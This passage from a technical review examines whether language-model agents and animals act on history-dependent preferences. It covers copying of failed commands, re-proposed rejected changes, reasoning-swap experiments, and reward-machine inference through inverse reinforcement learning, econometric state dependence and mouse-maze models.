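Here $a$ is the command, and "none", "neutral" and "failed" describe the record of it in the context. The first term on the right measures the effect of having the command in the context, and the second measures the effect of recording that it failed. The first term accounted for 83% of the increase. Recording the failure made repetition slightly more likely in the tool tasks and slightly less likely in the repair tasks.

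This is strong evidence of copying. The models hadn't produced the failed commands themselves, since Gumaan made them by adding typical errors to correct commands. So a commitment to past choices can't be the main explanation, unless a model treats any command in its context as one it chose. Describing the failure without quoting the command removed 76% of the increase, but telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help.

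When the models worked freely and made their own mistakes, deleting a failed attempt was the worst option and multiplied exact repetitions by 2.6. This seems to conflict with the first result, but deletion restores the context that led to the mistake. A model that always writes the most likely command will then make the same mistake again, without any record of having acted before.

### Rejected options that remain attractive

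In Gumaan's experiment, the record made a model more likely to repeat an action. A model may also repeat an action because it still prefers that action and would choose it even with no record. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, tested for this with three larger open-weight models: Gemma-4, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model tried to improve another agent, which operated phone apps, by choosing from 40 possible changes to its setup. The system kept a change if it raised the agent's accuracy by more than two percentage points. It stored the results of each test, so proposing a rejected change again could reveal nothing new.

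When the researchers showed the models a mostly random selection of rejected changes, the models rarely or never proposed them. But when the models worked through their own series of proposals, the rate was 32 percentage points higher on average. Between 28% and 63% of their valid proposals repeated a combination that the system had already tested.

Chen and colleagues then removed the whole history but kept the agent's current setup and the list of available changes. They measured how much a model favored the rejected changes by comparing its probability of choosing one with the probability for a random choice:

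$$\alpha = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of choosing a rejected change, and $q$ is the share of the available changes that have been rejected. If 8 of 40 changes have been rejected, $q$ is 0.20. A model that then chooses a rejected change 35% of the time has an $\alpha$ of 0.77, while a model that chooses at random has an $\alpha$ of zero.

All three models still favored the rejected changes when the prompt contained no history. They favored their other earlier choices about as much, so being rejected didn't make a change more attractive. The simplest explanation is that each model consistently rates the same changes as promising, and so proposes them repeatedly. This requires no history-dependent preference, although a choice model fitted only to the sequence of proposals might wrongly indicate a tendency to repeat past actions.

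Restoring the ordinary history made Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL-32B less likely to repeat rejected changes, but made Mistral more likely to. Compared with a neutral list of the changes, adding a sentence stating that they were already in use or had been rejected lowered the rate of repetition in all three models, by 16 points on average. Explicitly asking the models not to propose them lowered it by another 5 points, though this could be chance. These models are at least ten times the size of Gumaan's and could evidently use a plain statement about past failures.

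Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that five frontier models choosing experiments stayed close to candidates already in their context, and that removing this history restored exploration. This result and Chen and colleagues' experiment show why a tester should always measure what a model would choose without the history. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the history caused the repetition. The same uncertainty applies to the models that kept searching along a dead-end route.

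### The same lock setting by two routes

A record of past events could influence an action directly, as when a model copies from it, or through what the model infers from it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated these routes in two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching any locked file. A list at the start showed which files were locked. After some of the models' commands, a background job switched the lock on a random file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. A model therefore had to combine the original list with all later announcements to determine which files were locked.

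When the models wrote out their reasoning before each command, the share of attempts that involved a locked file fell from 22.8% to about 2% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.2% to about 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. In these short tasks, keeping the reasoning from earlier steps in the context made little further difference.

Old notes could cause mistakes. In one test, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. When Qwen3-8B did no new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it couldn't.

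The experiment also includes something close to a matched-state test. A file can be locked because it started locked and stayed that way, or because it started unlocked and the background job locked it. The correct action is the same in both cases. The table shows how often each model moved the file, with 122 prompts per row for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| File's present setting | How it got there | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning |
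|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Never changed | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Locked | Switched once | 14% | 3% | 32% | 2% |
| Unlocked | Never changed | 18% | 48% | 34% | 52% |
| Unlocked | Switched once | 3% | 30% | 4% | 4% |

Without reasoning, both models were more likely to move a file whose lock had been switched if it was now locked than if it was now unlocked. They were acting on the original setting. Their choices depended strongly on the route, but probably not because they preferred one route over another, since a model that fails to update an old fact would show the same pattern. Even with reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved a file after its lock had been switched to unlocked. It may have been unsure of the setting and left the file alone to be safe.

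### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

To see how the history influenced the action, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started locked or unlocked. In the first set, that file stayed as it started. They had the model write its reasoning for each prompt in a pair, then swapped the reasoning between the two prompts.

Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. Given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the file really was unlocked, they moved it in almost the same number of pairs, 45 and 41. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed the model's choice in at most two pairs.

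In more than half of the pairs, the model didn't move the file even in the unlocked version with its own reasoning, so an effect of the history was less likely to show up in those pairs. But the history rarely changed what the model did in the other pairs either, though it did change the probability of the command to move the file.

Qwen3-8B also followed the supplied reasoning when it had to work out the present setting from an announcement. It moved a locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning, and in 39 with the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Changing the history but not the reasoning again altered the move in at most two pairs. Swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B here, because it rarely moved the file with either version's reasoning.

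The models seem to have followed the plan in the reasoning more than the facts in it. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. In a related test, an accurate table showing which files were locked reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of attempts on locked files from 49% to 32%, whereas the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%.

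For Qwen3-8B, the history affected the action mostly through what the model wrote about it just before acting. This differs from Gumaan's result, in which a command in the context raised its own probability directly. Gumaan's models were much smaller and had to repeat or replace a particular string, so both results may be right. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning in only two models, both from one developer and with at most about 9 billion parameters. Supplied reasoning that contradicts the history might not affect a larger model's action.

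The swap also doesn't test for history-dependent preferences, because the two histories leave the file in different states, which call for different actions. A tester could instead swap the reasoning between the matched prompts about the half-built bridge, in which the model either began the project or inherited it. The reasoning would have to leave out who began the bridge, because otherwise swapping it would carry over part of the other history. If the choice to finish follows the swapped reasoning, the tester can check whether the builder's reasoning contains a more hopeful forecast or a reluctance to waste its own work. If the choice follows the history instead, the record must be influencing the model without going through its written reasoning, for example through copying.

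## Recovering a history-dependent reward from behavior

The tests described so far compare an agent's choices after different histories. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do something harder and work out what reward the agent is maximizing. It starts with the agent's policy, or a record of its actions, and looks for a reward that would explain the behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to a policy that earns as much of it as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

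Many different rewards lead to the same behavior, so a tester cannot infer an agent's reward from its behavior alone and then check whether that reward depends on history.

### Many rewards for one policy

The robot's three-square corridor has the coffee machine at the left end, a junction in the middle and the office at the right end. In this version, the robot gets a new order after each delivery, so it goes back and forth forever. The state is the robot's square and whether it is carrying coffee. Each delivery earns 5 units of reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

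A second reward leads to the same behavior. It pays 1.8 units for picking up coffee, charges 0.2 for each step the robot takes with coffee without delivering it, and pays only 3 for the delivery. Valued at the moment of pickup, one full trip is worth

$$1.8 - 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.81 \times 3 = 4.05$$

which is the same as $0.81 \times 5$, its value under the first reward. In general, for any function $h$ of the state, the reward

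$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

has the same optimal policy as $r$. Here $h$ is 2 when the robot has coffee and 0 when it doesn't. The added terms cancel along every route except for $-h$ at the starting state, which the robot can't change.

An observer therefore can't tell whether this robot values having coffee or only delivering it. A change in the environment could reveal the difference. If the coffee machine broke, a robot that earned 1.8 units for the move itself would keep going left, while one rewarded only for deliveries would have no reason to. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behavior in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two.

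The reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which Rawat and Rust mention, fits any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, much like the trajectory utilities that are consistent with any behavior. If the whole history replaces $s$, it fits any history-dependent behavior too. The tester therefore has to restrict the candidate rewards in advance, for example by considering only reward machines with a few nodes.

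### What a Markov reward rules out

Although behavior doesn't determine the reward, it can rule some rewards out if the tester makes assumptions about how the agent chooses. A common assumption is that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \tau H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\tau > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. Only one policy maximizes this total:

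$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the most the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$, including future bonuses. This is the formula that language models use to turn logits into probabilities, with $Q$ in place of the logits.

The right-hand side depends only on the state and the action. If the agent follows this policy for a Markov reward, and the tester observes the full state, the agent's action probabilities must be the same after every history that leads to the same state. A nonzero $\Delta$ in a matched-state test means at least one of these assumptions is false. It doesn't show which one, so the reward may still be Markov.

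For instance, the agent may not be maximizing an entropy bonus, in which case it can choose differently after different histories whenever two actions are equally good. An agent that copies its earlier actions doesn't follow the optimal policy either.

Or the tester may have missed part of the state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward for entering a room, but can enter only if it has already visited another room that contains a key. History affects only whether the door opens, but the reward seems to depend on history too, because the same move from the corridor sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. The paper's solution is to infer a separate machine that tracks how past events change the effects of actions, and to add that machine's current node to the observations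 before inferring the reward machine.

Statisticians have long had tests for how far back a sequence depends on its own past. But *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that these tests don't handle actions or the policy that chose them. Such a test could find that a robot's path depends on its past without showing whether the dependence came from the environment or from the robot's choices.

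### Left before coffee, right afterward

Now suppose a tester records only which square the coffee robot is on. At the junction, it goes left 90% of the time before it has coffee and right 94% of the time afterward. The log-odds of going left are about 2.2 before and −2.8 after. But if the reward depends on location alone, the policy above gives the junction only one value for these log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \frac{Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right})}{\tau}$$

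No reward on location alone can make this equal to both 2.2 and −2.8. (Without the entropy bonus, a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because every policy would then be optimal.)

A reward machine with two nodes does fit:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
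| Has coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | No coffee | 5 |

To check this, let $V_N$ and $V_C$ be the value of standing at the junction without and with coffee. From either end of the corridor the robot can only return to the junction, so each choice there takes two steps and discounts the future by 0.81. With $\tau = 1$, the values satisfy

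$$V_N = \ln\big(e^{0.81 V_C} + e^{0.81 V_N}\big) \qquad V_C = \ln\big(e^{5 + 0.81 V_N} + e^{0.81 V_C}\big)$$

The solution has $V_C - V_N \approx 2.74$. Without coffee, the log-odds of going left are $0.81 \times 2.74 \approx 2.2$, a probability of about 90%. With coffee, the log-odds of going right are $5 - 2.2 = 2.8$, a probability of about 94%.

If the tester adds "has coffee" to the state, an ordinary Markov reward of 5 for entering the office with coffee explains the behavior equally well. This description is better because whether the robot is carrying coffee determines what it can deliver, so it belongs in the state. The robot seemed to care about its past only because the tester had left this out. A robot that has to patrol four rooms in order, by contrast, might leave no physical trace of its visits. Which room comes next would then depend on its history, and the reward machine would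 describe something that the state doesn't contain.

### Searching for a likely reward machine

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring reward machines from an expert's behavior. The method needs a model of the environment, labels that mark relevant squares such as the office, and recordings of the expert's actions. Each action is recorded with the square the expert was on and the sequence of labels the expert had seen so far. The researcher must also specify how many nodes the machine has and which reward values are possible.

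The algorithm starts with a random reward machine. It uses the recorded labels to work out which node the machine would have been at before each action, then calculates the value of every available action at that point. The machine scores well if the expert usually chose the more valuable actions. The score also favors simple machines, in which most events earn nothing and leave the machine at the same node.

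Next, the algorithm randomly changes some of the machine's transitions and rewards. It always accepts the new machine if the score improves, and sometimes accepts it if the score gets worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre machine. As the search goes on, the changes become smaller and the algorithm accepts fewer that lower the score. This technique, called simulated annealing, in principle finds the best machine eventually, but it isn't guaranteed to find it within the 1,000 to 10,000 steps that Topper and colleagues used.

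They tested the method in three gridworlds. In one, the expert has to reach a charging station while avoiding lava, and has to dry off first if it gets wet. In the other two, it has to deliver coffee without stepping on decorations, and in one of these it can choose between weak coffee, which gives a reward of 1, and strong coffee, which gives 2. They then trained a new agent on each inferred reward machine and measured how much of the true reward it earned.

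| Gridworld | Nodes | Expert's average reward | New agent's average reward | Mistake in the inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging station | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Rewards charging while wet |
| Coffee | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | None |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 | Treats strong coffee as weak after a decoration |

The new agents could do better than the expert because the expert sometimes made random mistakes. But an agent can earn a high reward even if the method recovered the wrong machine. In the charging gridworld, the method got the rule about being wet wrong, and that rule is the part of the reward that depends on earlier events. The expert had rarely charged while wet, so the recordings contained little evidence about the rule. The mistake didn't lower the new agent's reward because the best route avoids water.

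The experiments also don't test whether a reward depends on history, because Topper and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct number of nodes, which was always more than one. They could have tested this by also fitting a machine with a single node, which is a Markov reward on the labels, and comparing how well each machine predicts actions that the algorithm hasn't seen. This is fairer than comparing how well they fit the recordings, because a larger machine can always fit those at least as well, since its nodes can all assign the same rewards.

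### What behavior can identify

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out how much of a reward machine a researcher can recover from an agent's behavior. They assume that the agent follows the policy that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, and that the researcher knows its exact action probabilities in each state after every possible sequence of labels up to some length. The researcher also knows the labels and the machine's maximum number of nodes, but sees neither the rewards nor the machine's current node.

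The method relies on the same reasoning as a matched-state test. If an agent's action probabilities in one state differ after two label sequences, those sequences must have led to different nodes. For example, the coffee robot's action probabilities at the junction differ before and after it visits the coffee machine.

The algorithm collects these pairs and looks for a machine that sends the two members of each pair to different nodes. It first tries a machine with one node, which fails if there is even one pair. It then tries two, three and so on, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Once it has found the nodes and the transitions between them, it uses a standard method to find rewards that make the agent's policy optimal.

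Shehab and colleagues prove that the resulting machine produces the same behavior as the true one after label sequences of any length, as long as the researcher knows the agent's behavior after sequences of length up to

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ the maximum number of nodes. For a robot patrolling four rooms in a grid of 16 squares, with up to four nodes, this comes to 256. In practice, sequences of length six were enough. The solver found six machines, which were all the same machine with its nodes numbered differently. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the length they used to nine, because the robot took longer to reach every node.

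Two machines that produce the same behavior can still rank trajectories differently. In another experiment, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeded, it earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it earned 0.2 once and nothing afterward. After either outcome, nothing it did could change its reward, so it moved at random. The solver found more than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes that were consistent with this behavior, and the smallest had one node fewer than the true machine.

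A matched-state test after success and after failure would find a $\Delta$ of zero, even though the two histories earned very different rewards. Asking for preferences directly could reveal the difference. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes an algorithm that queries a teacher about which of two sequences is better. It is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine in a reasonable number of queries, but the teacher also has to check each proposed machine and correct its mistakes. A language model could answer the preference queries, but its answers might not match how it acts.

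The method relies on exact probabilities, which is a bigger problem for tests on real agents. Estimates from a limited number of runs almost always differ slightly between histories. If the algorithm treats every small difference as real, it will add nodes that the true machine doesn't have and exaggerate how much the reward depends on the past. A tester therefore needs to count only differences too large to be due to chance.

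The method would also mistake learning for a history-dependent reward. If the labels recorded a slot-machine player's wins and losses but the state left out the player's beliefs, the algorithm would use separate nodes to explain choices that changed only because they had learned.

### Choosing which histories to compare

The method also requires the researcher to know which squares matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its extended algorithm receives only the sequences of squares the robot visited and the robot's action probabilities after each sequence. From these, it must infer which squares share a label and how the reward machine responds to the labels. In theory, sequences of the same length, $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, are enough.

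In practice, there are far too many sequences. In the patrol task, sequences of up to nine squares produced about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different nodes. Storing them took almost 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore designed a version that chooses which histories to compare:

1. Use short sequences to find a set of machines that fit the agent's behavior so far.
2. Sample some of these candidates, and generate pairs of longer sequences that end on the same square.
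3. Rank the pairs by how evenly they divide the candidates. The best pairs lead to the same node in half of the candidates and to different nodes in the other half.
4. Check the agent's action probabilities after both sequences in each of the top-ranked pairs. If they differ, rule out every candidate in which the two sequences lead to the same node.
5. Repeat with sequences one step longer until the remaining candidates differ only in how they name the nodes and labels.

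In the patrol task, the active search began with 1,152 candidate machines that fitted sequences of up to six squares, and it checked up to 250 pairs at each length. When it sampled 200 candidates at a time, it had found the correct machine by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The active search stored fewer than 300,000 pairs and took about an hour, half as long as using every sequence up to length nine.

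The researchers also tested a warehouse robot that had to pick up and drop off items while avoiding a danger zone. The active search, which sampled 100 candidates at a time, found the correct machine in all 15 trials by length 12. Random pairs had ruled out almost nothing by length 20.

A tester of AI agents can't try every history either, so a similar search could help. For example, the tester could list several hypotheses about why an agent finishes its own bridge, then choose the pair of histories for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. But the guarantee depends on the agent following an optimal policy and on the tester seeing the whole state. Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory that makes up for what an agent can't observe from memory that tracks its progress in a task. Their method is designed to uncover the second kind, and they leave connecting it to the first for future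 work.

### Past choices or lasting differences?

Economists face a similar problem when they study people. Someone who worked last year is more likely to work this year than someone who didn't. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two possible explanations. In "true state dependence", working changes a person's preferences, wages or opportunities. In "spurious state dependence", people differ in lasting ways that economists don't observe, and a past job is only a sign of who was likely to work anyway. Despite the name, "state dependence" here means dependence on past choices.

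He illustrates the distinction with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for working. In one version, each person's urn has a different mix that never changes. In another, everyone starts with the same mix, but each red draw adds red balls to that person's urn. In both, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again, but the draw itself changes that likelihood only in the second.

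The same confusion can arise in the logs of an AI agent that manages portfolios. Suppose half of its clients like oil stocks and half don't. The agent buys oil stocks in 80% of quarters for the first group and 20% for the second, regardless of what it bought before. In the combined logs, it buys them 68% of the time after a quarter when it bought them and 32% of the time after a quarter when it didn't. This gap comes only from the difference in what clients want, but it makes the agent look as though it sticks to its earlier choices.

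Heckman's remedy is to follow the same individuals over time and give each one a separate baseline:

$$d_{it} = \phi_i + \delta \sum_{t' < t} d_{it'} + U_{it}$$

Here $d_{it}$ is 1 if person $i$ works in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_i$ is the person's baseline, $\delta$ is the effect of each earlier period of work, and $U_{it}$ is random variation. If an economist uses one baseline for everyone, the differences between people inflate the estimate of $\delta$. Heckman used a more general model to study married women's employment. He found that past employment still had an important effect for women beyond their childbearing years, but that methods that poorly handled the differences between women greatly overstated it. These differences also faded over time, so a fixed baseline for each woman would not have fully captured them.

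Even a complete record of each individual may not be enough. Suppose each urn starts with one red and one black ball, and every draw adds another ball of the color drawn. The chance of two reds in a row is $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$. Suppose instead that each urn has a fixed share of red balls, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average chance of two reds in a row is again $\frac13$. The two kinds of urn give the same probability for every sequence of draws of any length, so we couldn't tell them apart from any record of draws.

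### Resetting the agent and rewriting its past

An experimenter could distinguish the urns by returning one to its starting point and forcing the first draw to be red or black. If the forced draw changes the chance of red on the next draw, that urn's draws depend on earlier ones. Economists can't return a person to an earlier point in life and assign them a different career, but a tester can do something similar with an AI agent.

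For the portfolio manager, the tester would give fresh copies of the same model the same client instructions, then choose at random whether each copy's record shows earlier purchases of oil stocks. The record then can't be evidence of which clients like oil. If the copies with oil purchases in their records still buy more oil than the others, the record itself must be affecting the choice.

Heckman calls this kind of effect "true", but it might not involve preferences, because his category also includes changes in prices and opportunities. So the tester also has to match the copies' portfolios and market information, as in any matched-state test.

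Replaying histories also helps with reward inference. A tester could get the expert from the charging gridworld wet and then place it next to the station, instead of waiting for this to happen by chance. With an open-weight language model, the tester can read the answer probabilities directly, which avoids the sampling error that could add false nodes to a reward machine. Changing what the agent's actions do, as in the broken coffee machine example, can help distinguish rewards that lead to the same behavior in the original environment.

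Finally, the tester can check an inferred reward machine against new histories. If the reward machine has only the nodes "no coffee" and "has coffee", the agent should behave the same way at the junction after one visit to the coffee machine as after ten in a row. An agent that tends to repeat its recent moves would be more likely to go left again after ten visits. An algorithm could fit this behavior by adding a node for each extra visit, but the reward machine would then need more nodes every time the tester tried a longer history. That would suggest that the agent is continuing a pattern rather than following a reward that depends on a few past events.

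## What reward inference has shown about animals and AI agents

Topper and colleagues had written the true reward machine themselves, so they could compare each machine they inferred with it. Nobody can do this with an animal, or with an AI agent whose preferences came from training. Researchers instead hold back part of the recorded behavior, fit a reward to the rest, and check how well it predicts the part they held back.

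### Thirsty mice in a maze

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied records of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 locations. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

Their method, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse pursues one of several goals at a time and that each goal has its own reward. An observer can't see the goals or when the mouse switches between them, so SWIRL infers both from its movements. If $z_t$ is the mouse's goal at step $t$ and $s_t$ its location, the past can enter through two parts of the model:

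$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t) \qquad\qquad r_z(s_t, s_{t-1})$$

The first is the probability of the next goal. A mouse that reaches the port while seeking water is likely to switch to another goal and keep it after leaving, so its goal preserves some information about where it has been. The second is the reward under goal $z$, which can depend on the previous location as well as the current one. Ke and colleagues compared four versions:

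| Version | The next goal depends on | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Current goal | Current location |
| I-2 | Current goal | Current and previous locations |
| S-1 | Current goal and location | Current location |
| S-2 | Current goal and location | Current and previous locations |

They fitted each version to 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%. Both additions improved the predictions, and all four versions beat a single fixed reward. Rewards that used the last three or four locations predicted even better than S-2.

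Three goals fit the data best, and the researchers labeled them water, home and explore. S-2's reward for exploring shows the effect of the past most clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7 for reaching it.

### A timer missing from the state

A constant desire for water could produce the same pattern. Whether the port can give water depends on how long ago the mouse last drank. A mouse that was at the port a moment ago has probably just drunk, so it gains nothing by staying. SWIRL's state leaves out both the time since the last drink and the mouse's thirst. The time belongs in the state because it affects which outcomes the mouse can reach. If the state had included both, a reward that ignored the past might have predicted the movements just as well.

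Ke and colleagues attribute the history-dependent reward to the 90-second rule. They suggest that longer histories improved the predictions because the mice didn't know the whole maze and relied on where they had been, in which case the past affected the mice's beliefs.

The researchers simulated an agent with a history-dependent reward for water, and only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. This shows that SWIRL can find such a reward when there is one. To test whether it also infers one when there is none, they could simulate a mouse that always values water equally, give the port a hidden timer, and fit the same four versions.

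Including history made SWIRL's predictions worse on a second dataset, from mice wandering an empty arena without rewards. SWIRL predicted which short behavior, such as grooming or sniffing, would come next. The versions without history, S-1 and I-1, did better than their counterparts with history, S-2 and I-2. Ke and colleagues conclude that this behavior depends only on the present. But they also suspect that the way they prepared the data hid the effect of history, because they had merged repeated behaviors into single steps of very uneven length. If so, the result is weak evidence that the past didn't matter. The history-dependent reward also had many more values to estimate from the same data, which could have lowered its score.

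The arena records included measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Its correlation with SWIRL's inferred rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across five goals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted a different model, in which rewards vary at random, to behavior from the same experiment and found a correlation with dopamine of about 0.3. These correlations therefore don't clearly show which model describes the reward better.

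### History that changes the goal

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) models history as affecting an animal's behavior only through switches between goals. Its model, PRISM, uses a recurrent network to estimate the probability of each goal from the record of the animal's behavior. The reward for each goal is Markov.

PRISM was tested on the same maze data. The scores below are average log-probabilities per move, and the last column converts them into the typical probability each model assigned to the mouse's actual move.

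| Model | Score on held-back data | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM with one goal, so a fixed reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| SWIRL, version S-2 | −0.73 | 48% |
| PRISM with three goals | −0.65 | 52% |

This might suggest that history affects which goal a mouse pursues but not how much it values each outcome under that goal. However, S-2 isn't the strongest version of SWIRL, since Ke and colleagues had already found that longer histories predict better. The result also depends on the type of network. When Sheng and colleagues replaced PRISM's recurrent network with a transformer, the score with three goals was −0.87, no better than with one.

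PRISM may also have an unfair advantage. At each step, its network estimates the mouse's goal from the mouse's location and current action. If the reported scores use these estimates, the model's input includes the move it is supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to have a goal that makes it go left 90% of the time or one that makes it go right 90% of the time. Without the current move as input, a model would give "left" a probability of 50%, but a model that receives a left move as input can infer the first goal and raise that probability to as much as 90%. A fair comparison would require a version of PRISM that uses earlier actions but not the current one.

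Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM in a simulated gridworld where they knew how the past affected the agent's goal. The agent heads for one corner, and each barrier it meets adds 15 percentage points to its chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner, up to 90%. Giving up resets the count. PRISM's estimates of the goal followed this hidden count, and it predicted the agent's moves best. A model in which the next goal depends only on the current one predicted them almost as well, although it can't count barriers. Models can therefore have similar predictive accuracy even when they differ greatly in how they represent the past's effect on an agent.

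Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM also recovered both rewards most accurately, but in their table a method with one fixed reward had a smaller error for the first corner (2.06, compared with PRISM's 2.40).

The simulated agent gives up because its designers programmed it to. An agent that cared only about reaching the first corner might also give up after several barriers, if it took them as evidence that the way was blocked. Under PRISM, both agents would count as switching goals.

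Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of a robot arm moving objects. Without any labels, it divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Sheng and colleagues suggest that artificial agents also switch between goals. But people operated the arm remotely, so the recordings show how people pursue goals. The phases may not depend on history either, since a camera image shows whether the gripper is holding something.

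### Language models in three games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) inferred preferences from the choices of three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In every round, each player received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

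- In the public goods game, the number was a contribution. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing part of their remaining tokens if their joint contribution was too small.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number was how much effort to put into using a shared resource that could run out.

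Choices also had stated effects on the environment, which the researchers counted separately from the money. Their Preference-Behavior Model gives each outcome the utility

$$U = \frac{\theta_{env}\,E \;+\; \theta_m(1-\theta_a)\,X \;+\; \theta_m\theta_a\,Y \;-\; \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|}{10}$$

where $X$ is the language model's total money, $Y$ its partner's and $E$ the environmental outcome. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and $\theta_a$ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

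The rest of the model describes how an agent turns these preferences into choices. The agent can discount future gains by a factor $\delta$, look only one step ahead in some rounds, occasionally choose at random, and tend to repeat its last action.

### Where the past enters the model

Each step's reward is the change in utility that it produces. Without discounting ($\delta = 1$), the changes over three steps add up to

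$$[U(s_1)-U(s_0)] + [U(s_2)-U(s_1)] + [U(s_3)-U(s_2)] = U(s_3) - U(s_0)$$

The present utility $U(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent ranks its options by final utility alone. With discounting, the timing of future gains matters too. As with other Markov rewards, past gains affect the choice only through the present state, which here includes the running totals.

The exception is the bias toward repetition, $b$. Leaving aside the random choices and one-step planning, the probability of action $a$ is

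$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a) + bR_a}$$

where $Q$ is the action's value, $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow values, and $R_a$ is 1 if $a$ was the agent's last action and 0 otherwise. If all 11 actions are equally good, a $b$ of 1 raises the probability of repeating the last one from 9% to 21%. A negative $b$ makes repetition less likely.

A tendency to repeat isn't always a sign of $b$. Some of the scripted partners copied the model's previous contribution, so a model with a preference for equal payoffs would have a reason to contribute the same amount again to match its partner. With such a partner, the model's previous action is part of the state because it determines what the partner does next.

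The formula also treats repetition as a habit, not something the agent values. When the agent plans ahead, it ignores its future tendency to repeat. Suppose action A gives 10 units of reward today and none tomorrow, while B gives 8 on both days. An agent with only the habit plans to choose A and then B, for a total of 18, but may repeat A tomorrow. An agent that also gets 5 units from repeating an action because it values consistency would get 21 from choosing B twice, so it starts with B. The two agents therefore make different first choices, before either has an action to repeat.

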